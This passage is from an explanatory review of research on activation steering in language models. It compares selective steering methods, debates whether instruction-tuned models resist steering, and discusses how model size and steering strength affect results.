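With the boundary at 10 and α at 1, a token at 7 moves to 13, one at 9.5 moves to 10.5, and one at 12 does not move. This method best preserved performance on ordinary tasks. In multi-turn conversations, it also repeated earlier text the least, while a fixed vector repeated it the most.

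The other selective method moves every token below the boundary to the same target position. When used to steer Llama towards honesty, it lowered scores on ordinary tasks because activations for neutral text also fell near or below the boundary. Selective steering therefore helps only if the boundary separates the unwanted behaviour from both the opposite behaviour and neutral text.

### Do instruction-tuned models resist steering?

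When Macocco and colleagues steered pretrained-only models, the outputs expressed the concept but became much less fluent. On the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, concept scores barely rose, fluency stayed close to 2, and most outputs looked just like unsteered ones. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering.

Instruction-tuned models can be steered, including Golden Gate Claude and the Llama model in the Eiffel Tower experiment. In SteerScope, A-PSR raised the concept score by more than 1.3 points on both instruction-tuned Gemma models. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector also worked beyond the scenarios they built it from. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

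Part of the disagreement may come from steering strength. Macocco and colleagues do not report testing a range of strengths, although they recommend it for future work. A vector that is too weak produces fluent text without the concept, as happened with the Eiffel Tower model at low strengths. An instruction-tuned model might need a larger vector than its pretrained-only version.

The type of method also matters. The three steering methods that Macocco and colleagues used derive their interventions from activations, without training on the steered model's output. SteerScope offers some support for their finding with methods of this kind. Even with a choice of fourteen steering strengths, difference of means raised the concept score by only 0.31 and 0.46 points on the two Gemma models. However, Yang and colleagues did not test pretrained-only versions, so their results cannot show that instruction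 tuning was the reason for the small gains.

The steering target may also matter. An instruction-tuned model has learned to do what the user asks, and steering it towards carrots conflicts with a request to "Imagine a world". Steering towards honesty or positive sentiment conflicts much less with answering a question or summarising an article. A fair test would steer both versions of a model towards both kinds of target over a full range of strengths, and compare the concept scores at equal fluency.

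### Larger and newer models

Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But Braun and colleagues found that larger models responded better to steering and lost less quality, across a range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Both studies included Qwen3, so the model family does not explain the difference.

The studies used different targets, parts of the network and ways of setting the strength. Braun and colleagues measured how each model responded as they swept the strength over a wide range. If activations are larger in bigger models, a test without such a sweep would tend to make those models look resistant to steering.

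SteerScope's results on model size are mixed. Difference of means produced a larger concept gain and a smaller fluency loss on the 9B model than on the 2B model, but the supervised steering vector's concept gain fell from 0.706 on the 2B model to 0.193 on the 9B. Layer 20 is at a different relative depth in the two models, so size may not have caused either change.

The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters. The newest is Qwen3.6 27B, on which Herbster and colleagues repeated their experiments. They report that their methods also restored honesty and compassion in Qwen, and that the method that damaged Llama's ordinary performance under honesty steering did not damage Qwen's. Outside researchers cannot run the same tests on models available only through a company's interface, because steering requires access to the model's activations.
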